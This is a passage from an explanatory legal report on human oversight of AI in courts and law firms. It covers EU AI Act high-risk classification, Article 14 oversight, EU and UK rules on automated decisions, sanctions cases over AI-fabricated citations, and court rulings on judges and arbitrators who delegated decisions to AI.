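| Anonymises judgments | Not high-risk | The work is purely administrative |
| Assigns cases by workload and specialisation | Not high-risk | This could change if it also assessed whether the court has jurisdiction |
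| Sorts new claims by type | Exempt | It loses the exemption if it recommends whether a claim is admissible |
| Polishes the style of a judgment that a judge has written | Exempt | The content must stay the same |
| Lists factual questions that a judge's draft has not addressed | Exempt | It must not suggest the answers |

Searching and reasoning are sometimes hard to distinguish. The Commission exempts a public case-law database that accepts questions in ordinary language and summarises the results, but treats a system that suggests precedents after analysing the facts of a case as high-risk. A judge could paste those facts into the database's search box and perhaps get similar help. Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends, not on how a judge uses it.

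A court that officially adopts a general-purpose chatbot to draft judgments would take on the duties of a provider under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, because it would be changing the system's intended purpose to a high-risk one.

### Why a human reviewer does not change the class

The European Commission considers a tool can be high-risk even if it only assists and a judge always decides, because human review does not change the system's purpose and point 8(a) itself covers assistance. Human oversight is a duty that follows from high-risk classification, so providing it cannot exempt a system from that classification. Software that drafts payment orders is high-risk whether a judge studies each order, releases four hundred with one click or never sees them.

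Human involvement can matter indirectly, through an exemption in Article 6(3) that the Commission calls the filter. A provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk if its intended task is one of the following:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
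- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing the file

Providers assess this for themselves, but the Commission wants them to read the conditions narrowly. A system that profiles people, by using personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability, health or finances, can never qualify for the filter. A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting a system into harmless parts. For example, software that only groups similar claims by their facts could be exempt, but if it also finds earlier decisions and suggests text for the new one, the whole combination is high-risk. The Commission applies the same approach to AI agents that work through linked steps.

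Under the filter, who writes first matters more than how much work the judge does. A system that improves the style of a judgment the judge has already written is exempt, but one that writes a draft for the judge to revise is high-risk, even if the judge revises every paragraph and may have spent just as long on it. A specific recommendation about the case also rules out the "preparatory" exemption, even if a person reviews it afterwards.

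### What oversight must achieve

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. These safeguards and measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use.

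The overseers must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Applied to the court with four hundred payment orders a day, they might look like this:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What the judge might need |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A warning that it often miscalculates interest on consumer loans |
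| Remain aware of automation bias | Training with examples of wrong orders that looked right |
| Interpret the output correctly | A view of the invoice and the contract term behind each figure |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to reject or rewrite a single order |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | A button that halts the batch without losing the files |

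Most of this concerns the power to override. Article 14 requires human confirmation before anyone acts on an output only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match, with an exception for some law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses. For other high-risk systems, a well-equipped human on the loop could in principle be enough, and the word "reverse" suggests that correction after the event can be part of the oversight. Courts have less scope to rely on such oversight, because recital 61 of the Act says that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity", although a recital guides interpretation and does not create a duty by itself.

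Article 14 also concerns what overseers are able to do rather than how well they do it. It sets no minimum reading time or catch rate (the share of serious errors in the reviewed material that the reviewer finds). The provision on automation bias requires only that people can stay aware of the bias, which is much easier to arrange than getting them to resist it. Even if a supplier delivers well-designed software, a court could give its judge only three seconds for each order.

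The deployer's duties fill part of this gap. Article 26 (reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*) requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, although the Act doesn't specify this. The deployer must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system's performance and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A judge handling individual orders may be unable to suspend the software, so the court also needs a human in command.

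If a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about individuals, the deployer must also tell those individuals that it is using the system.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet to legal AI. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. The EU said it did this because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then. It covers quality management, so providers still have no harmonised standard for human oversight.

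If a system is already on the market before December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities, presumably including courts, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Private arbitration institutions have no such deadline. The grace period covers a system's type and model, so an institution could buy a new copy of a 2027 award-drafting system in 2031 and still have no duty under Article 26, provided the design had not changed significantly.

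### When a decision is solely automated in the EU

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives individuals a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Companies have no such right, because the GDPR protects only natural persons.

A court payment order clearly has legal effects. It is less clear whether a demand letter does, since the debtor owes the same amount before and after receiving it. In some countries, however, a formal demand puts the debtor in default and starts interest running, which strengthens the case that it has legal effects.

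Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* lists three exceptions to Article 22, which allow a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Adding a token reviewer does not exempt a decision from Article 22. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned organisations against fabricating human involvement. They expected the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

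The Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied an unfavourable credit score. When OQ asked for the data behind the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weightings as a trade secret, and said that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

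The Court wanted to avoid a gap in legal protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA. OQ also could not get an explanation from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

This could affect suppliers of legal AI. Suppose an insurer that pays for policyholders' lawsuits refuses every case that an outside company's software scores below 40 out of 100. Even though a member of staff signs each refusal, the outside company may be the one making an automated decision. The Court did not say how heavily the insurer would have to rely on the score for that to be so. The case also concerned a probability value, so it remains open whether a draft judgment that a judge nearly always signs would count in the same way.

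In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to list the situations in which solely automated decisions are lawful. The new wording would also confirm that a business can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. This proposal is separate from the one that became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which leaves Article 22 unchanged. The Article 22 proposal had apparently not become law by mid-October 2026, when *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) still described the article as the EU's restriction on solely automated decisions and linked it to an €825 million fine on Uber.

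### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK replaced its own Article 22 on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR took effect under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. They do the following:

- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. In judging this, an organisation must consider how far it reached the decision by profiling.
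- Article 22B restricts such decisions where they rely on special category data, such as information about health.
- Article 22C requires safeguards. People must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.
- Article 22D lets ministers specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

The word "meaningful" closes a loophole. An older ICO guide, *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, defined a solely automated decision as one with no human involvement at all. Read literally, that definition would exempt a decision from the rule if a person had made a single careless click.

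The new articles are also more permissive than the EU's. The law firm Slaughter and May describes the position as more relaxed for organisations that use no special category data. They no longer need one of the old exceptions and can generally automate a significant decision if they provide the safeguards. But many legal files contain such data. For example, a firm that uses software to accept or refuse personal injury clients will process their medical details. It would then need their explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis that also meets a test of substantial public interest.

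The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on 31 March 2026. Under this guidance, the new provisions apply only if a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and there is no meaningful human involvement.

Under the draft, a reviewer should have real authority, understand the system and have the power to override it, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. Chambers, a legal directory, reports that in the ICO's view the person must also be able to influence the decision before it takes effect. If a lawyer checks refusals a week after the firm has sent them, those refusals are still solely automated decisions.

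Human review therefore has two roles in UK law, as the law firm Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains in advice for London's councils. Review before a decision helps determine whether the decision counts as solely automated. The law can also require review afterwards, for instance when someone asks for human intervention after an automated refusal. This later review can correct a mistake, but it doesn't change whether the original decision was solely automated.

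Evidence from recruitment suggests that organisations overestimate how much meaningful human involvement their decisions have. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, reports that many described their tools as decision support, but the ICO often found no meaningful human involvement. The sample is small and does not cover legal work, but a law firm that uses software to sift potential clients could easily make the same mistake. An ICO impact assessment (2026) also found evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

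A low rate of disagreement between reviewers and an AI system can be a warning sign. In 2019 the ICO advised organisations to look for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. According to Data Protection Report (2019), decisions reviewed this way may effectively count as solely automated. The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system. Approval records alone prove little, so a firm would need other evidence of real review, such as corrections or written reasons.

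The Information Commission replaced the ICO as the UK's data protection regulator on 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, the new regulator still described its final guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" in the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

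Regulations in force since 12 May require the regulator to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The regulator was collecting evidence on AI agents for the code until 20 November, on subjects including security, logging and who counts as the controller, the body legally responsible for the use of personal data (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

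### How the rules fit the four levels

No level of human involvement guarantees compliance with both kinds of law. The table applies to decisions that involve a high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects for an individual.

| Level | AI Act, from December 2027 | Data protection law, now |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Acceptable if the person who approves is competent and the system allows effective oversight | Outside the rule only if the person's involvement is meaningful |
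| Human-on-the-loop | Possible in principle, though recital 61 points courts towards a gate | Probably solely automated for any output that nobody considers before it takes effect |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | Hard to reconcile with Articles 14 and 26 | Solely automated, so the EU needs an exception and the UK requires safeguards |
| Human-in-command | Necessary for suspending the system, but no substitute for power over individual outputs | Not involvement in the individual decision |

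Human review that takes a decision outside the data protection rule may still not satisfy Article 14. A judge who checks every proposed payment order against the file and rewrites several each day is meaningfully involved by any ordinary standard. But if the supplier never disclosed that the software misreads a common type of loan agreement, the judge cannot understand the system's limits as well as Article 14 requires. If the court has also not trained the judge, it is breaching its own duty under Article 26.

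Conversely, a system might have effective oversight under Article 14, at least outside the courts, and still make solely automated decisions. Suppose a trained official watches orders go out, sees warnings about unusual cases, and can halt the system or reverse an order. If the official looks at only 30 of the day's 400 orders before they take effect, the other 370 are probably solely automated decisions. Data protection law applies to each decision separately, so one system can produce some decisions that are solely automated and others that are not.

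## What lawyers answer for at each level

A lawyer answers for work sent or filed in their name, whoever or whatever drafted it. The rule predates AI, as lawyers have long signed documents that trainees and paralegals wrote. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the English High Court treated AI research like a trainee's work or the results of an internet search. A lawyer has a duty to check any of these before relying on it.

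The lawyer whose name is on the document therefore remains responsible whichever level is chosen. The level mainly affects who else is responsible, and for what.

### Where the rule comes from

Lawyers owe their clients competent work and owe the court honesty, a duty known as candour. They must also supervise the people who work for them. In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) holds solicitors accountable for work others do on their behalf, and forbids them to mislead a court, even by omission. In the United States, each state has its own rules, most of them based on American Bar Association (ABA) models.

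Under the ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), lawyers who use generative AI need a reasonable understanding of what their particular tool can and can't do. How thoroughly they must check its output depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has manually checked a tool's summaries of a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate may not have to reread every contract in the full set. Before filing anything in court, though, the lawyer must check it for errors, including false citations. Partners must set clear policies on AI and make sure staff receive training.

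The opinion also rules out relying on AI alone for tasks that call for professional judgment, which limits how far US lawyers can remove humans from the loop. ABA opinions are advisory, so state bars and courts can depart from them.

The *Guide for Using Generative AI in the Legal Sector*, published by Singapore's Ministry of Law on 6 March 2026, is also non-binding. It links the amount of oversight to the risk. A legal professional should review court submissions and legal advice before using them, but for lower-risk work that is easy to correct, it may be enough to monitor the system and check samples. Lawyers remain "ultimately accountable for all work product", so a firm that checks only a sample of its routine letters still answers for the ones it didn't read.

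Some courts now specify what a lawyer's signature confirms. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), where "UK" stands for an anonymous appellant, the Upper Tribunal described a change to its claim form for judicial review. The lawyer must now sign a statement of truth confirming that every case cited exists, can be found at the citation given, and supports the point made. A lawyer who signs this and has cited false cases should ordinarily expect the tribunal to refer them to their regulator. The statement can't prove that anyone read the cases, but it makes it much harder for the lawyer to claim that the signature was a formality.

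### What courts have punished

The first well-known case is *Mata v Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. A lawyer for a passenger suing an airline over an injury researched the law with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed the resulting document without reading the cases in it. The High Court recounts that when the New York court asked for copies of cases it couldn't find, the lawyer asked ChatGPT to summarise them instead of looking for them. Judge Castel found bad faith, partly because the lawyers had stood by the cases after others questioned them, and fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly.

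In *Ayinde*, a homeless man brought a claim against a London council. A charity, Haringey Law Centre, acted as his solicitors, and his barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that did not exist. The council's solicitor wrote twice to say the cases could not be found. The barrister drafted a reply that dismissed the false citations as "cosmetic errors", and the law centre's solicitor in charge approved it, asking only that "me" and "I" be changed to "we".

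A first judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. The High Court then referred the barrister and the solicitor to their regulators. The barrister denied using AI to prepare the document, but the judges thought she had either deliberately invented the citations or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and that either would be contempt of court. They decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because of unanswered questions about the people who had trained and supervised her. They cleared the law centre's paralegal completely because she had passed every query to the barrister or the solicitor and followed instructions.

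The High Court heard a second case at the same time, in which Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from two banking companies. Al-Haroun had done legal research with AI tools, and his solicitor repeated it in a witness statement without checking it. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and one of the invented decisions bore the name of the judge dealing with the application. Al-Haroun accepted responsibility and tried to absolve the solicitor, but the judges still referred the solicitor to the SRA. They did not refer a barrister who had seen the papers and advised against the application, and who had not put the material before the court.

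The Upper Tribunal case, decided in November 2025 and published in 2026, concerned a solicitor who had checked too little of other people's work. His brother, whom he described as a "very junior caseworker", wrote the legal arguments, which cited several false cases. The solicitor said another member of staff then completed the claim form and signed it in his name, but he couldn't say who. He also believed his staff couldn't use AI at work, although anyone with access to Google can use it.

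The judges referred the solicitor to the SRA. In their view it made no difference whether a trainee or ChatGPT had inserted the false cases. They added that a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through is "likely to be more culpable" than a lawyer who misses their own, because the supervisor has also failed to help the junior develop.

In the United States, the Sixth Circuit's *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026) arose from lawsuits over a fireworks show in Tennessee. The appeal judges found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact in the briefs. They ordered the two lawyers to say who had written the briefs, whether AI had been used, and how the citations had been checked. The lawyers refused to answer and called the order void.

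The judges fined the lawyers $15,000 each and ordered them to pay double costs and the other side's legal fees for three appeals. They also referred the matter to the chief judge to consider discipline. They didn't penalise the client, because they had no evidence that he took part. The judges never established whether AI had written the briefs, and they didn't need to. They adopted a California court's rule that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified".

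How a lawyer responds when AI errors are discovered can affect the penalty. In a Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had breached professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions against only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, took responsibility for the brief's errors despite having received it at the last minute. By contrast, a Florida lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations was fined and referred to the state bar, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

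Invented evidence can be as serious as invented law. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT made up police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

### Discipline, sanctions and negligence

These cases mostly involve court sanctions and referrals for professional discipline. A client may also sue for negligence. The same false citation can lead to all three, but each has a different purpose and requires different proof.

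| Type of action | Who brings it, and why | What they must show | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court sanction | The judge or the other side, to protect the proceedings or recover wasted costs | Depends on the sanction, from careless work to deliberate deceit | Public criticism, costs, a fine or the end of the case |
| Professional discipline | The regulator or bar, to protect the public and the profession's standards | A breach of professional rules, whether or not anyone lost money | A warning, a fine, suspension or loss of the right to practise |
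| Negligence claim | Usually the client, to recover a loss | That the lawyer owed a duty, took too little care and caused the loss | Compensation, often paid by an insurer |

The lawyer's state of mind matters most for the harshest sanctions. In England, a judge can make a lawyer pay the other side's wasted costs for negligence alone. Contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison, requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true. This is why the solicitor in the Al-Haroun case did not face contempt proceedings. Similarly, the Sixth Circuit judges could award fees and double costs for a frivolous appeal without finding any intent, but had to find bad faith before adding the $15,000 fines.

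Lawyers can also be disciplined without being dishonest. According to Canadian Lawyer's *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*, the lawyer used AI to help draft a response to the SRA and then to draft an email explaining that response. Both contained wrong citations, and the tribunal banned the lawyer although nobody had alleged dishonesty.

The hardest part of a negligence claim may be proving a loss. The claimant in *Ayinde* had received accommodation before the costs hearing, so the false citations may have caused him little loss. A client whose case ends because of the lawyer's conduct is in a stronger position. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York imposed sanctions for AI-generated citations that ended the case, and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who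 had uncovered them. Even then, a client who sued would normally have to show that the original case had some chance of success.

*AI hallucinations and professional liability*, a commentary by barristers at Gatehouse Chambers, treats the Upper Tribunal ruling as a guide to how courts may approach negligence claims over AI. This is plausible because a judge deciding whether a firm took reasonable care would probably look at what the profession expects. But the tribunal was deciding whether to refer lawyers to their regulators, and it awarded no compensation to clients.

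### How responsibility changes with the level

If a human is in the loop, the lawyer who approves the document answers for all of it, including the parts they didn't touch. This is true even if the software let them only approve or reject it. In the debt-collecting firm, a lawyer who releases a demand letter has adopted its interest calculation as well as its opening line. A colleague who only comments on the draft is less exposed, as the barrister in the Al-Haroun case was.

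None of these rulings concerns software that sends a document unless a lawyer stops it. The nearest guidance for a human on the loop comes from the cases on supervision, which suggest that the monitor's responsibility is greatest after a warning. The High Court referred the solicitor in *Ayinde* partly because he had received a clear letter about the false cases and done too little about it. Similarly, a lawyer monitoring outgoing demand letters would be hard to defend if they learned that a debtor had already paid and another letter to that debtor still went out.

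The absence of a warning is not a complete defence. The first judge in *Ayinde* held that the whole legal team, including the solicitors, had to make sure the claim was correct. The law centre had never checked barristers' citations but now requires its staff to do so. A firm that puts a human on the loop would likewise need to explain how that person was supposed to notice a bad letter.

A document produced with the human out of the loop may still carry a lawyer's name. The solicitor in the Upper Tribunal case was in a similar position, because someone else signed the form for him and he had not checked the arguments attached to it. A lawyer who gives an AI agent standing permission to file motions should expect the same treatment, even if the signature is valid under the court's electronic filing rules. If a payment reminder carries only the firm's name, the firm answers for it, along with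 any partner who unreasonably decided that nobody needed to read it.

The people in command answer for which tools staff may use, what training they receive, and how much work each reviewer has. The High Court told heads of chambers and managing partners to take "practical and effective measures", and warned that judges in future cases would ask whether they had done so. The judges also noted that plenty of professional guidance had not been enough, so a written AI policy that nobody enforces is unlikely to satisfy them.

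Firms can face consequences too. In US federal trial courts, Rule 11 normally makes a firm jointly responsible when one of its lawyers breaches the rule, which is why the firm in *Mata* shared the fine. In a 2026 English case, *Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop*, a judge referred a solicitor, the solicitor's firm and its director to the SRA (Solicitor News, *Judge refers solicitors to SRA over AI-generated fake case citations*).

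More people therefore tend to become responsible as a firm moves away from having a lawyer approve each letter. The lawyer whose name is on the letter still answers for it, the monitor answers for problems they miss or ignore, and the partners have to justify a system that sends letters out unread.

### What a contract with the vendor can shift

A firm owes duties to the court and to its clients, and it cannot transfer them to the company that sold it the software. The SRA regulates solicitors and their firms, and a software company does not come under its authority merely by selling them a drafting tool. At most, a contract with the company lets the firm recover some of its money afterwards.

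The guide from Singapore's Ministry of Law divides the work in a similar way. Vendors are responsible for offering security features, data protection and "foundational integrity", and users for choosing a suitable tool and using it with sound judgment. The guide also advises lawyers to check whether the vendor will indemnify them (cover their losses) if the output infringes copyright, though such an indemnity would not cover a firm whose AI system had missed a limitation deadline.

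In their standard terms, vendors commonly decline to guarantee that the output is accurate, tell the customer to check it, and cap compensation. English courts can refuse to enforce such a cap if it is unreasonable, under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. But a law firm would not be an especially sympathetic claimant, because it understands contracts and knows it has to check its own work. Courts may also be reluctant to let a lawyer recover from a vendor a fine for the lawyer's own misconduct.

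The firm can't easily pass the risk to its clients either. Under the ABA's model rules, a lawyer may not make an agreement with a client that limits malpractice liability in advance unless the client has an independent lawyer for that agreement.

The level of human involvement affects how strong a firm's claim against the vendor would be. If a lawyer approved a draft containing an invented case, the vendor can reply that the lawyer should have found it. That argument is harder to make if the lawyer pressed the stop button in time and the software sent two hundred letters anyway, because the override was part of what the firm paid for and careful reading would not have prevented the failure. A firm that relies on monitoring should therefore seek a contractual promise that the override and alerts will work, and that the vendor will keep logs that can prove any failure.

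### The reviewer as a "moral crumple zone"

One objection is that a nominal reviewer may take the blame for failures they had no real chance of preventing. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

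Chiodo and colleagues call this scapegoating and use the Uber crash as their main example. In their account, criminal and civil liability fell on the employee in the driver's seat, despite allegations that the company's technology and safety culture were at fault. Uber settled with the victim's relatives but faced no criminal charges. They conclude that designers should also answer for failures, and that the human should take total liability only if they acted maliciously or with serious negligence.

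Law firms could easily create the same problem. If a firm gives a junior lawyer an hour to approve forty briefs and one contains an invented case, the firm can blame the junior for approving it.

The usual reply is that lawyers are not in a safety driver's position. They accept the duty when they join the profession, they are trained to check sources, and they can refuse to sign. An invented case is also easier to detect than a pedestrian the software has misclassified. As the High Court pointed out, the barrister in *Ayinde* could have searched the National Archives' case-law website or visited a law library. She had weeks to do so after the council raised the problem.

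This reply works for most of the sanctions cases described here, because anyone who checked could have found the error. It is weaker when the problem isn't visible in the draft, as when an AI agent has discarded an unfavourable case. A trainee who needs the job is also less free to refuse than a partner.

Courts already make some allowance for this. The High Court cleared the paralegal and asked the barrister's regulator to examine her supervision, and the Upper Tribunal placed more blame on the supervisor than on the junior who wrote the arguments. But these allowances were for a person's place in the hierarchy. No judge in these cases had to decide how to treat a competent lawyer whose firm had given them too little time or a misleading screen. The fairest approach would be to hold reviewers responsible for errors that a careful lawyer could have found with the time and documents available,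 and the people in command responsible for the rest.

Chiodo and colleagues also describe a trade-off they consider unavoidable. Long exchanges between lawyer and program make a mistake hard to trace, but they leave a record that helps explain how the document came about. If the lawyer only approves the finished draft, it is easy to say who made the final decision but much harder to see how the program reached its result. For a court filing, the signer answers for everything, which avoids much of this problem. The problem returns when the firm, its insurer and the vendor argue over how to divide the loss.

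The paper cites English mesothelioma cases as a possible model for dividing liability. Workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after exposure at several workplaces, and nobody could prove which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, made each negligent employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. A court could similarly divide a loss between a law firm and a vendor according to how much each had added to the risk. But within months Parliament reversed the proportional rule for mesothelioma, making each responsible employer liable to the victim for the whole amount. The courts have also been cautious about extending these cases to other kinds of harm.

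## When a judge or arbitrator has let a machine decide

The parties to a lawsuit or an arbitration are legally entitled to have a particular person decide their case, either the judge who hears it or the arbitrator they chose. If that person lets someone or something else decide, a court may annul the decision even if the result was correct. By contrast, a client who receives a sound contract has little reason to care whether a partner, a trainee or a program wrote it.

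This rule against delegation is much older than AI and applies to human helpers as well as software. An adjudicator breaks it by adopting someone else's answer instead of deciding the issues.

The four levels of human involvement can't be used to tell whether a judge or arbitrator has let a machine decide. A judgment or award has no effect until a judge or arbitrator issues it, so even a judge who signs an AI's draft without reading it is a human in the loop.

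### The help an adjudicator may accept

Judges have long used clerks for research and often for first drafts. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) recounts a case in which South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal considered the same practice in arbitration. In 1999 Milo, then a trainee lawyer, assisted Peter Reynolds, who was arbitrating a commercial dispute. Reynolds explained his views and how he wanted the award written, Milo wrote a first draft, and Reynolds restructured it and made substantive changes. The losing company learned of this from Reynolds's itemised bill and argued that he had delegated the decision to his clerk.

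The company lost. The parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work, which could include writing a first draft under the arbitrator's direction, but the assistant could never take over the decision. The judges asked "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". Milo's account of this case is hardly neutral, but the test is clear and applies equally to software.

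Reynolds had formed a view before Milo wrote anything. An arbitrator who uploads the file to a chatbot and asks for an award may have no view of the case and learn the outcome from the chatbot's draft. The parties in the Reynolds case had also consented to an assistant, but parties cannot consent to a chatbot they don't know about.

### The Quebec award

On 22 April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award on this ground in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). It was the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026).

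A care home claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health body for a period when it had beds available but received no payment. Their agreement allowed 90 days for written notice of a dispute, but the care home gave notice almost three years after the health body's final refusal. The arbitrator heard half a day of argument in July 2025 and a month later dismissed the claim as too late.

The care home and its association first challenged the result, arguing that the 90-day limit unlawfully shortened the three years that Quebec law allows for such claims. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument, and the award would have stood had it been the only one, because a court can't reopen the merits of an award even to correct a mistake of law. Quebec's Court of Appeal had also upheld a similar notice requirement.

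Their second argument was that the arbitrator hadn't followed the agreed procedure, which covers how an arbitrator deliberates as well as how the hearing runs. Sheehan gave several reasons why the chosen arbitrator must write the decision. The parties had selected him from a list of ten. Arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret so that the award reflects only their own opinion. Writing is also part of deciding, since people often discover that their first impression was wrong when they try to justify it. Sheehan still allowed research assistants, clerks and help with translation or citations, as long as the decision-maker remains responsible for the writing.

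The evidence was in the award. The arbitrator had cited an article that nobody could find, three court decisions whose reference numbers led to unrelated cases, and an arbitral award that didn't exist. These were the only authorities he relied on for his own reasoning. The health body objected that there was no expert evidence of AI use, but a civil case requires proof only on a balance of probabilities. Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and had also failed to review the outcome. He set the award aside and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

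The arbitrator's failure to review is better supported than his delegation of the decision. An arbitrator could decide unaided that a claim was late and then ask a chatbot for cases to support that conclusion. This would be careless, but the decision would still be his own. Sheehan's reasoning partly answers this objection: the false authorities were central to the award, and looking for them might have made the arbitrator reconsider. On this view, checking the law behind a decision is part of making it.

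Under the ruling, an award might still survive if the AI's part was minimal or concerned a minor point, so a court has to weigh how serious the breach was and how much it affected the outcome. Sheehan also distinguished earlier cases about Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that Canada's immigration department uses to display applicants' files. Those challenges had failed because the evidence showed that an officer, not the software, had made each decision.

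### The South African school case

The High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026), delivered on 31 July, arose from divorced parents' dispute over school fees. The father wanted to move two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge, a lawyer sitting temporarily, ordered that the children stay. The errors were in his second judgment, which put that order into force while the father tried to appeal.

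Both legal teams accepted a list of 11 discrepancies, although the table in the appeal judgment has 12 entries. Some citations led to the wrong case, and some quotations contained text from other cases. The acting judge cited one nonexistent case, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, in five paragraphs. In his judgment, he attributed some of the references to the mother's junior barrister, but the father's lawyers agreed that she had supplied none of them.

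All three appeal judges left the order in place. Two thought it was right and declined to discuss AI. Justice Ingrid Opperman wrote a separate opinion. She called an AI hallucination the most plausible explanation for *Lubbe* but made no finding that the acting judge had used AI. She had not asked him, because she thought he should explain himself to a professional body rather than in a private talk between judges.

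Opperman could not conclude that a machine was the true decision-maker. If she had, she would have found a breach of section 34 of South Africa's constitution, which gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided in a fair public hearing. But it was certain that invented cases are not law and that the father was entitled to a decision based on real law, so she worked through the facts and the genuine authorities herself. She reached the same result as the acting judge.

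Opperman also sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates practising lawyers. South Africa's system for disciplining judges works poorly after an acting judge's term ends, but the council still has authority over the person as a lawyer.

Milo considers her opinion the leading judicial discussion of the subject in the common-law world. The opinion is careful, but its authority is limited because it is one judge's reasoning on a question the majority chose not to address.

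### What happens to the flawed decision

India's Supreme Court is much stricter. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, decided on 2 July 2026 and quoted by Opperman, it set aside a company tribunal's decision and sent the case back. The judges held that a decision must be set aside if even "an iota of fake or hallucinated material" enters the decision-making, whether or not it affected the result.

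The Indian rule is easy to apply, and the losing party doesn't have to prove what influenced the judge. But it can be harsh on people who did nothing wrong. In the school case, it would have set aside an order that three appeal judges considered right, and left the children's schooling uncertain until someone decided the matter again. Sheehan's weighing exercise is more flexible, but it requires a court to estimate what an arbitrator might have thought if they had read real cases.

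Opperman's solution, deciding the matter afresh, seems fairest where it is available. It gives the parties a human decision based on real law without another round of litigation. Courts usually can't do this for an arbitral award, because the parties agreed that the courts would not decide the merits. This helps explain why the care home had to start again and the parents did not.

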